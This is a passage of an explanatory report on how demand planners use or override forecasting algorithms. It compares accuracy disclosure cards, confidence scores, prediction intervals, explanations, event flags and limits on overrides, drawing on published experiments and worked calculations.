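Suppose the 12 promotions were for frozen food, the average miss for promotions of all products is 50, and the true averages of the product categories have a standard deviation of 10. The weight is 100 ÷ (100 + 75) = 0.57, so the pooled figure for frozen food is 0.57 × 35 + 0.43 × 50, or about 41. With 48 promotions and the same average, the weight would be 0.84 and the pooled figure about 37. A firm needs a fair number of categories to estimate the standard deviation, so merging is safer if it has only three or four.

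Searching the results for the worst categories exaggerates the algorithm's failures. Suppose a firm has 20 categories with 12 promotions each, and the algorithm's true average miss is 35 in all of them. The worst category will still show an average miss of about 51 by chance. If the firm then warns planners about that category, the average miss will probably return to about 35 the next year, and the firm may credit the warning for the improvement. The firm can avoid this mistake by choosing which conditions to warn about for a reason other than their past errors, such as an input that the algorithm lacks. It can also use one year's data to find weak categories and the next year's data to calculate the figures it publishes.

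### A one-page disclosure

Machine-learning developers already have a standard format for this kind of information, the model card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 as short documents that describe a model's purpose, how its developers tested it, how well it performs for different groups or conditions, and its limits. They mostly serve people who are choosing or auditing a model. Planners need something shorter that also includes the planners' own accuracy and instructions on what to do.

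The card below is an invented example for frozen food at one warehouse. The errors are in cases per week, and a negative bias means the algorithm forecasts too low. Above the table, the card would state the algorithm's version, the test dates and the known limits: "The algorithm uses past sales and promotion dates. It does not use the size of the discount, store displays or competitors' actions."

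| Condition | Weeks tested | No-change forecast's average miss | Algorithm's average miss | Final forecast's average miss | Algorithm's bias | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady week | 200 | 16 | 10 | 13 | +1 | Accept the forecast unless you know of a specific event it leaves out |
| Promotion in the calendar | 12 | 60 | 35 | 24 | −28 | Add about 28, or more for an unusually deep discount |
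| Two weeks after a promotion | 24 | 45 | 26 | 25 | +20 | Subtract about 20 |
| New product, under 26 weeks of sales | 18 | 33 | 34 | 29 | Unclear | Check retailers' commitments and similar launches, and order in small batches |

In steady weeks, overrides raised the average miss by 3 cases. If planners changed only 50 of the 200 forecasts, each change added an average of 12 cases of error. This is a strong reason for planners to leave steady-week forecasts alone unless they have private information.

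Planners already improve the promotion forecasts, so the card should encourage them to continue and give them a starting point. The 28 is only a rough guide, since it has a standard error of about 11. The card may help most in the weeks after a promotion, because most of the algorithm's error then is a consistent bias, yet planners have barely improved on its forecasts. For new products, the algorithm does no better than the no-change forecast, and the planners' lead of 5 cases could be chance. A planner should therefore look for more information and limit the cost of a mistake rather than try to decide which forecast to believe.

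When a bias is stable, the firm could correct it in the software. Fildes and colleagues (2025) analyzed six company datasets and found that a debiasing procedure improved forecasts planners had already adjusted. If the firm adds such a correction to the algorithm, it has to remove "add about 28" from the card at the same time.

### Tables, warnings and confidence scores

There is little direct evidence for tables. The accuracy card in Mozannar and colleagues' traffic-light experiment was not a fair test of them, because it had poorly chosen categories and no recommended actions. More detail isn't necessarily better. In one set of experiments, a detailed format reduced people's preference for algorithmic advice.

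A firm could instead show a warning only when a planner is about to make a doubtful choice. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) tested something close to this. Participants played forecasters at a manufacturer supplying supermarkets. For each of 41 months, nine of which had a promotion, they saw a statistical forecast and could change it. When participants in one group were about to leave the forecast unchanged in a promotion month, or change it in any other month, the system advised them to do the opposite.

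The advice encouraged better use of the system, but participants often ignored the advice and their forecasts did not become more accurate. Perhaps this is because people tend to discount advice when they know their own reasons better than the advisor's. The paper also cites earlier research in which recommending an action improved decisions more than giving information did, while information helped people learn more about the task. A warning that gives both information and a recommendation ("the algorithm was 28 cases too low in the last 12 promotions, so consider raising this forecast") might therefore work better than either alone.

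A firm can also use machine learning instead of fixed rules to trigger warnings. Petropoulos and colleagues describe a method that picks out the forecasts most likely to benefit from an adjustment and suggests a range for it. Planners would then see fewer warnings, but they might find it harder to tell why a particular forecast had one.

Simple flags are at least easy to read. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a scheduling tool with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom regularly planned shifts. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. An overview marked the days when planners needed to act, and participants identified these days with average scores of at least 0.94 out of 1. They scored only 0.28 to 0.50 when they had to use shaded ranges to identify the days with the most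 or least certain forecasts.

A confidence score gives the probability that a forecast is right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people. The scores helped workers trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but did not improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that to make better decisions, people may also need knowledge that lets them correct the AI's errors. The workers had nearly the same information as the AI, but planners often know something the algorithm doesn't, so the scores could help them more.

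Other results are less encouraging. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer in a question-answering task. Rechkemmer and Yin found something similar with speed dating.

A confidence score can also be wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 76% of participants who had help judging an AI's confidence recognised that it was underconfident, significantly more than without the help. The same help reduced trust in an overconfident AI. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) adjusts accurate scores using prospect theory's account of how people misjudge probabilities. The adjustment improved decisions, but a planner who compared the adjusted scores with actual results would find that they didn't match and might stop believing them.

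A confidence score for a demand forecast also needs a margin of error. A firm could write, "In 7 out of 10 weeks like this one, demand was within 12 cases of the forecast."

### Prediction intervals

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain demand a stated share of the time. If a firm's 90% intervals are accurate, demand falls inside nine out of ten of them. In theory, a planner could follow the algorithm closely when the range is narrow and rely more on private information when it is wide.

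Experiments suggest that intervals make advice slightly more persuasive without helping people judge its quality. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, most of whom predicted the results of sports games. Adding an interval to an advisor's forecast made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose it over their own. In one study, participants given good advice followed it about 8 points more often than those given random advice, but the interval's effect did not depend on whether the advice was good.

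However, the sports studies only partly tested how intervals could help planners. Within each study, every game had an interval of the same width, such as 15 points either side of the forecast, so people couldn't use the intervals to tell which forecasts to doubt. If intervals widened for promotions, planners could see that those forecasts were less reliable.

A shaded 95% interval had no detectable effect on how closely 79 students followed an algorithm's forecast in Leffrang and Müller's *Should I Follow this Model?* The students forecast the number of hospital beds occupied by COVID-19 patients, saw the algorithm's forecast and could then revise their own. They followed the algorithm less when they instead saw 20 lines showing possible future paths, even though its median error was 10.9 and theirs was 17.7. In a later experiment with 239 people, *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series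 Forecasts* (Leffrang and Müller, 2025) again compared the two formats with a plain forecast, and its conclusions favour intervals.

Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, studied a task close to a planner's job. They gave participants a single forecast, a 50% prediction interval or a 95% prediction interval, and asked how much to produce. Making too little cost either twice or half as much per unit as making too much. The intervals did not improve decisions, and they made participants respond less to the difference in costs.

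An interval can be hard to use for this task because few people could work out by eye where in it the best plan lies. For example, when underproduction costs twice as much as overproduction, the best plan has a two-thirds chance of covering demand. If errors follow a bell curve, that plan is 0.43 standard deviations above the forecast, which is 64% of the way from the forecast to the top of a 50% interval but only 22% of the way to the top of a 95% interval. Goodwin and colleagues suggest a simple rule for using intervals, and calculate that it would give nearly optimal decisions with 85% intervals.

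In Rollwagen and colleagues' study, hospital staff's average confidence in their decisions fell from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale when they saw 95% intervals. Lower confidence could be appropriate for an uncertain forecast, but these staff had often misread the intervals. When they also saw a chart of last month's forecasts and actual results, they were better at finding the days with the most uncertain absence forecasts, but no better on the study's other questions. Everyone saw that version last, so practice may explain the improvement.

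A firm that publishes intervals should check their coverage, the share of past outcomes that fell inside them. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that software usually makes intervals too narrow, often dramatically, while decision-makers tend to reject very wide ones as uninformative.

The firm has to check coverage separately for each condition. Suppose its 90% intervals contained demand in 86 of 90 steady weeks and in 4 of 10 promotion weeks. Overall coverage is exactly 90%, but coverage in promotion weeks is only 40%. The firm should also check whether demand was above or below the range in the weeks the intervals missed. If it was above the range in all six missed promotion weeks, the forecast for promotions is too low, and widening the interval would not fix that.

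Small samples limit this check too. With 12 promotions, even a correct 90% interval has about an 11% chance of containing demand in nine or fewer of them. The chance of eight or fewer is under 3%, so that result would be a good reason to suspect the interval.

The firm could also build a range directly from its 12 past errors. If the next promotion resembles the earlier ones, its error has an 11 in 13 (85%) chance of falling between the lowest and highest past errors. This method doesn't assume that errors follow a bell curve, and planners can easily understand "the range of our last 12 promotions".

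### Overload, stale figures and relabelled weeks

Extra information can make planning worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal ran an experiment, reported in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, in which participants chose production levels from either past demand alone or past demand plus scenarios for the coming period. Those who saw the scenarios chose levels further from the best ones. The scenarios made people more likely to mistake random movements for real changes. A four-line card gives planners less to take in than a set of scenarios, but a firm can reduce the amount further by showing only the line that applies to the forecast on their screen.

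Figures also go out of date. The firm should recalculate them whenever it changes the algorithm or its inputs, by running the new version on past weeks. Between changes, it can compare recent errors with the card. Suppose the card lists an average miss of 10 cases in steady weeks, and the absolute errors have a standard deviation of 8. If the average miss over the last eight weeks was 17, the standard error is 8 ÷ √8, or 2.8, so the recent average is 2.5 standard errors above the published figure. A gap that large is worth investigating, though a firm that monitors hundreds of products will get some false alarms. Until the firm finds the cause, it can mark the line as under review.

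Planners may also relabel weeks to justify overrides. Goodwin and colleagues note in their 2011 paper that forecasters in some companies tweak forecasts merely to justify their role, and a card with the advice "adjust in promotions" gives them a reason to call more weeks promotions. Relabeling would also distort the figures and make the algorithm's weakness in promotions harder to see. If planners label 18 steady weeks as promotions, the algorithm's average miss in "promotions" falls from 35 to (12 × 35 + 18 × 10) ÷ 30 = 20.

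Taking the labels from the promotion calendar prevents most of this. But planners sometimes know about an event that isn't on any calendar, so the system could let them add an "other event" label, with a short description, before the sales come in. The firm can then check those weeks separately. If the algorithm misses by about 10 cases, as it does in steady weeks, and the overrides make the forecasts worse, planners are probably using the label as an excuse.

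## Would explaining the algorithm or restricting overrides work better?

Planners who are told how accurate an algorithm is may still not understand its forecasts, and they can still change them. A firm could instead explain how the algorithm works or limit how planners can change its forecasts. Explanations have often changed how much people rely on an algorithm but have rarely improved their decisions. Limits on overrides look more promising, especially when planners report special events and software does the calculations, but they can do harm when planners know something important that the software can't use.

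### Showing what is in a forecast

Feddersen used a forecasting program called Prophet, which adds up separate effects. For Memorial Day in 2016, it started from a general sales level of 72 units, subtracted 28.4 for the time of year and 16.5 because the day was a Monday, and added 43.1 for the holiday, for a forecast of about 70. A planner who sees this breakdown knows not to add anything more for the holiday. An accuracy table wouldn't show that the holiday is already included, but the breakdown doesn't show how far off the holiday estimate tends to be.

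In Feddersen's experiment, online workers reviewed two-week forecasts for three Walmart food products. One group saw only the forecasts, and a second also saw the breakdown. A third saw both and could change parts of the breakdown, for example by redrawing the yearly pattern.

| | Forecast only | Breakdown shown | Breakdown shown and adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 75 | 77 | 78 |
| Forecasts changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
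| Size of changes, relative to those a perfect forecast needed | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Final error ÷ algorithm's error | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Standard deviation of that ratio | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

People who saw the breakdown made smaller changes, and their results varied least. Those who could adjust its parts left more forecasts unchanged, but their adjustments sometimes made the forecasts much worse, because dragging one weekday's effect changes the forecast for every occurrence of that weekday. The differences in average accuracy were not significant, though, so the breakdown did not clearly improve the forecasts. People who received no explanation were the most confident that they understood the algorithm.

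The participants had no private information, so almost any change was likely to make a forecast worse, yet a bonus rewarded improvements without penalising mistakes. Feddersen calls this a worst case. The experiment therefore can't show whether a breakdown helps planners who have private information. The groups may also have differed from the start, because workers signed up for each version separately. The version without explanations took less time and so paid more per hour, which may have attracted more experienced workers.

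### When an explanation changes reliance

Explaining an accurate algorithm can make it look unimpressive. In *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) gave participants identical advice from algorithms that varied in complexity and transparency. Revealing a simple algorithm reduced use of its advice, while revealing a complex one increased it. Participants who thought an algorithm was too simple used its advice much less, but thinking it too complex had no significant effect.

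This is awkward for demand planning, where much of the software still uses exponential smoothing. A version of that method beat 92.5% of the teams in the M5 competition, but a planner who learns that it just moves last month's forecast partway towards last month's sales may decide they can do better by hand. An accuracy figure next to the explanation might prevent the disappointment, but the experiment's abstract doesn't mention combining the two.

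*The effects of disclosing an algorithm's inner workings and analytic thinking* (Pinzger, 2025) found that a short explanation can be enough. Participants played the head of a toy company who needed a demand forecast for a new product. A product manager expected sales of 70,000 units, and a data scientist's algorithm forecast 50,000. Some participants read how the algorithm classified social media posts as positive or negative, and how the data scientist had trained it on one set of data and checked it on another.

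Among the 196 people who passed the attention checks, those who read the explanation reported giving the algorithm 56.8% of the weight, compared with 55.7% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a second experiment, 90 people each made four such decisions after reading one of three descriptions. The average weight on the algorithm was 47.2% with almost no information, 59.9% with a short explanation and 58.5% with a long one full of examples. The last two averages don't differ significantly, so the evidence that too much detail lowers the weight is weak.

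The two experiments may disagree because their comparison groups were told different things. In the first, everyone learned that the algorithm combined data from several sources. In the second, the least informed group learned only that the data scientist had built an algorithm. Perhaps most of the effect came from telling people about the inputs, which would fit the finding that naming an algorithm's inputs improves demand predictions. But Pinzger's products were fictional and had no actual sales, so the study can't show whether people who relied more on the algorithm made better decisions.

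### When an explanation makes decisions worse

At a large fashion company, employees decided how many products to send to each store with help from one of two algorithms. The algorithms performed about equally well, but employees could understand how only one of them worked. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) found that when employees felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from the algorithm they couldn't understand and performed better with it. The abstract gives no effect sizes.

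To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions. They describe "overconfident troubleshooting", in which someone who can follow an algorithm's reasoning thinks they have found a fault in it and rejects a good recommendation. Employees couldn't do this with the opaque algorithm because they couldn't follow its reasoning. They also seem to have trusted it because respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it. A firm could also ask such colleagues to introduce an accuracy report, but their endorsement would raise reliance in every demand condition, including those where the algorithm performs poorly.

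*Learning in Human-AI Collaboration* (Jiang, Argote and Singh, 2025) suggests that who benefits from an explanation may depend on skill. In the experiment, 288 people predicted house prices with the help of AI. People learned to make better predictions on their own from transparent models, especially those with few variables. They were less likely to discount good advice when the model was opaque or more complex. The weakest participants did best with a transparent model of moderate complexity, and the strongest did best with an opaque one. A new planner might therefore learn to forecast better from an explanation, while an experienced one might only find more reasons to disagree.

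### Explanations compared with feedback

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing explanations with performance information. Across two experiments, 1,511 online workers estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. They then saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's predictions, either overall or for that couple. Half of the groups learned after each prediction what the couple had decided.

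The table shows the estimated effects in standard deviations. A negative effect on error is an improvement.

| What people received | Weight on advice, first and second experiment | Final error, first and second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes after each prediction | +0.30, +0.27 | −0.16, −0.05 (not significant) |
| Explanation of the AI in general | +0.15, +0.09 (not significant) | −0.06, 0.00 (neither significant) |
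| Explanation of the single prediction | +0.13, +0.14 (neither significant) | −0.05, +0.01 (neither significant) |

Feedback increased reliance two to three times as much as explanations did, but barely improved accuracy. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to more extreme reactions. If someone's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%, a final answer of 80% overshoots the AI and one of 30% moves away from it. With feedback, the share of answers that overshot rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People often moved away after following the AI had made an earlier answer worse than their first estimate.

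A report on many past forecasts, sorted by demand condition, might provoke fewer extreme reactions than single outcomes do, but Ahn and colleagues did not test such a report. Their result is stronger evidence against explanations than for performance disclosure.

### Letting planners flag an event

Planners often know that something is about to happen but misjudge how much it will affect sales. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) proposes human-guided learning, in which the planner only marks a week as special and software estimates the effect from earlier weeks with the same mark. If demand exceeded the algorithm's forecast by 35, 41 and 47 units in the last three marked weeks, the software adds about 41 units to the forecast for the next one.

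*COLLABORATIVE HUMAN-MACHINE LEARNING SYSTEM* (2025), a patent application that grew out of this research, explains the reasoning. A planner who adjusts a forecast has to judge both the size of an event and how far to trust the information about it. A 10% chance of 100 extra units should raise the forecast by 10, the same as a certain 10 units. People tend to focus on the 100 and neglect the 10%, whereas software can learn from past data how reliable such information has been.

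In a related method, integrative judgment learning, planners still enter a number, but the software adjusts how much weight it gets. If a planner's past increases averaged 60 units and demand rose by only 30, the software would halve the next one. The reweighting that improved the retailer's upward overrides in the four-company study worked in much the same way.

Brau and colleagues compared these two methods with four established ones, in a laboratory experiment and with data from a retailer. The retailer's data covered more than three million events, according to a University of Arkansas summary. Human-guided learning was more accurate than ordinary overrides, correcting planners' past bias, averaging the two forecasts, or adding the planner's own estimate of the event to the model. It was about as accurate as integrative judgment learning.

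The laboratory task suited flags very well. Demand started near 100, rose by 5 each period and varied by no more than 3 around that trend, except when an event added between 35 and 47 units. Software that added the average of 41 would be off by at most 6 units on an event's effect, and few real promotions have such similar effects. The retailer's data are a harder test because the firm already used a sophisticated machine-learning system and the study took place during the COVID-19 pandemic.

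How well a yes-or-no flag works depends on how much events vary. If the lift from a promotion has a standard deviation of 30 cases, the average of ten past promotions will predict the next lift with a squared error of 900 + 900 ÷ 10 = 990. A planner whose own estimates are typically off by 50 cases has a squared error of 2,500 and should just flag the event. A planner who knows the discount and the display, and is typically off by only 20, has a squared error of 400. A flag can't match that, because its squared error stays above 900 however many past promotions are averaged.

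The patent application also describes a later test on 1.9 million forecasts for 121 products in 1,590 stores. Planners had changed about 577,000 of these forecasts, and the software seems to have treated any change, up or down, as a flag. In a statistical model, demand was 1.4 units higher in a flagged week than the other inputs implied, and 0.3 units lower in the week after. But using a single flag for both promotions and lost customers pulls the estimate towards an average that fits neither, so a firm would do better with a separate flag for each kind of event.

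The planners in that data set had entered ordinary overrides, and might have behaved differently if they had known that only the flag would count. *Human judgment*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, warns that forecasters may also try to outsmart automatic bias correction. A planner who wants more stock could flag events that don't exist. If real events add 60 cases and a third of the flags are false, the software will learn an effect of only 40 and forecast too little for the real events.

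### Taking the override away

In a survey reported in the patent application, only 3% of respondents relied solely on statistical models for forecasting, while 44.8% adjusted the software's forecasts. Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, has gone further than most by trying out a system in which buyers must follow the algorithm's order recommendations, which they used to be free to ignore.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *AI vs. Human Buyers* that the algorithms had fewer stockouts and held less stock than the buyers. Buyers panicked during local COVID-19 lockdowns and ordered too much, which made orders swing more widely further up the supply chain. The algorithms learned how each supplier's delivery times and delivered quantities were changing and adapted. Similarly, managers at the European online grocer ordered more than the algorithm advised in 2020 and still ran out more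 often.

The abstract gives no figures, and three of the four researchers worked at Alibaba. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of removing overrides. Buyers who had the new algorithm's advice and a good report on its performance might have done at least as well as the algorithm alone.

Revilla and colleagues separated these effects more cleanly in a randomised experiment at a large consumer-goods supplier. They assigned 1,888 products sold through a Chinese online retailer to three groups. The algorithm forecast 873 products alone. For 746 products, forecasters could intervene in two of the six steps in the process, the ones that split demand between regions and weighed the supplier's forecast against the retailer's. For the other 269, they could intervene in all six. The 15 forecasters each had more than four years' experience. The table shows the average percentage error of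 forecasts two weeks ahead.

| | Algorithm alone | People in two steps | People in all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New products (under six months old) | 81% | 100% | 199% |
| Established products | 50% | 31% | 55% |

Letting people intervene at every step more than doubled the error for new products. For established products, people improved the forecasts when they could intervene in two steps, but not when they could intervene in all of them. Over 13 weeks, however, intervention at every step gave the best score for established products. A blanket ban on overrides would therefore have lost useful knowledge about these products.

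The results for new products contradict those from the car-parts retailer, where managers improved stocking decisions for new parts. Their knowledge of the local cars may have helped them, whereas perhaps nobody knows how a new shampoo will sell in its second month. The figures also come from only the last week of the experiment, in April 2020, when the pandemic may have made demand unusual.

Some firms may prefer a milder limit. Feddersen's review describes an experiment by Goodwin (2000) in which people had to request an adjustment explicitly or give a reason for it. They made fewer harmful adjustments and kept the beneficial ones. Researchers have also proposed blocking overrides below a minimum size, since small ones rarely help. But planners can avoid the block by making a bigger change, and Feddersen notes that overly restrictive software has led to larger and more harmful adjustments.

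### Recommendations that expect to be ignored

A firm that can't or won't remove overrides could design its recommendations for planners who will follow only some of them. The crudest way is to exaggerate. If a planner would have ordered 140 cases and always moves halfway to the recommendation, the software could recommend 60 to get the best order, 100. But a planner who trusted the software and ordered 60 would run short. Exaggerating would also ruin any accuracy report, because the published numbers would no longer be the algorithm's best estimates.

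A more honest method is to recommend plans that still work if the planner ignores part of them. Suppose ordering twice a week costs a shop $10 in waste if the manager places both orders, but $50 in lost sales if the manager skips the second. A single large order always costs $20 in waste. If the manager places the second order with probability a, the two-order plan costs 10a + 50(1 − a) on average, which is below $20 only when a is above 75%. Managers at Zara followed fewer than 70% of price recommendations, and at that rate the software should recommend the single order.

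This approach needs a stable adherence rate, but performance disclosure is meant to change that rate. The firm would have to remeasure adherence after every new report, separately for each demand condition.

### Which option suits which products

The choice depends mainly on whether planners have private information, whether they can recognise the conditions where the algorithm is weak, and how often those conditions occur. A small calculation connects the three. Suppose the algorithm misses by 10 cases in ordinary weeks and by 60 in promotions, while a planner misses by 20 in both. Each override of a promotion then saves 40 cases of error, and each override of an ordinary week adds 10. If promotions are a share p of all forecasts, overrides reduce total error only if

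(share of promotions overridden ÷ share of ordinary weeks overridden) > 10(1 − p) ÷ 40p

| Promotions as a share of forecasts | How many times as likely a planner must be to override a promotion as an ordinary week |
|---|---|
| 2% | 12.3 |
| 10% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 0.6 |

Even overriding at random does some good when the weak condition is common, but planners have to be very selective when it is rare. The car-parts managers were only about 1.1 times as likely to override a recommendation that needed changing as one that didn't. At that ratio, overrides in this example would be worth allowing only if promotions made up at least 19% of forecasts. If disclosure tripled the ratio, overrides would be worth allowing at 10% but still not at 2%.

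Overriding the algorithm's forecast for a promotion doesn't help if planners have no private information, however selective they are. The table shows how this applies to the main cases.

| What planners know | Can they recognise the weak condition? | How often it occurs | Most suitable option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful beyond the algorithm's data | Makes no difference | Any frequency | Final recommendations, with regular checks on the algorithm |
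| That an event is coming, but not its size | Yes | Often, with similar effects | Flags, with software estimating the effect |
| An event's likely size as well | Yes | Often | Free overrides, with accuracy reported by demand condition |
| Something useful | Not reliably | Often | Performance disclosure, to teach them the condition |
| Something useful | Yes | Rarely | Overrides on request, with a reason, and a list of what the algorithm leaves out |
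| Something useful | No | Rarely | Final recommendations, with a way to report emergencies |

A firm will usually need several of these options. It could block overrides on orders for tinned soup, use flags for routine promotions, and let planners override the forecast when a large customer cancels a contract. An explanation is worth adding where planners keep double-counting factors, as the European grocer's planners did with weather and discounts, because a breakdown shows what the forecast already includes.

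These recommendations rest on separate experiments with different tasks. No study appears to have compared planners who were told the algorithm's accuracy by demand condition with planners who were given an explanation of the same algorithm. Nor does any appear to have compared either group with planners who could only flag events, or with an algorithm whose recommendations were final. Brau and colleagues compared six ways of combining people and software but did not include performance disclosure. It is also unclear how much disclosure planners would still need if they could only flag events. They could probably do without the accuracy figures, but without a list of the forecast's inputs they might flag promotions it already includes.
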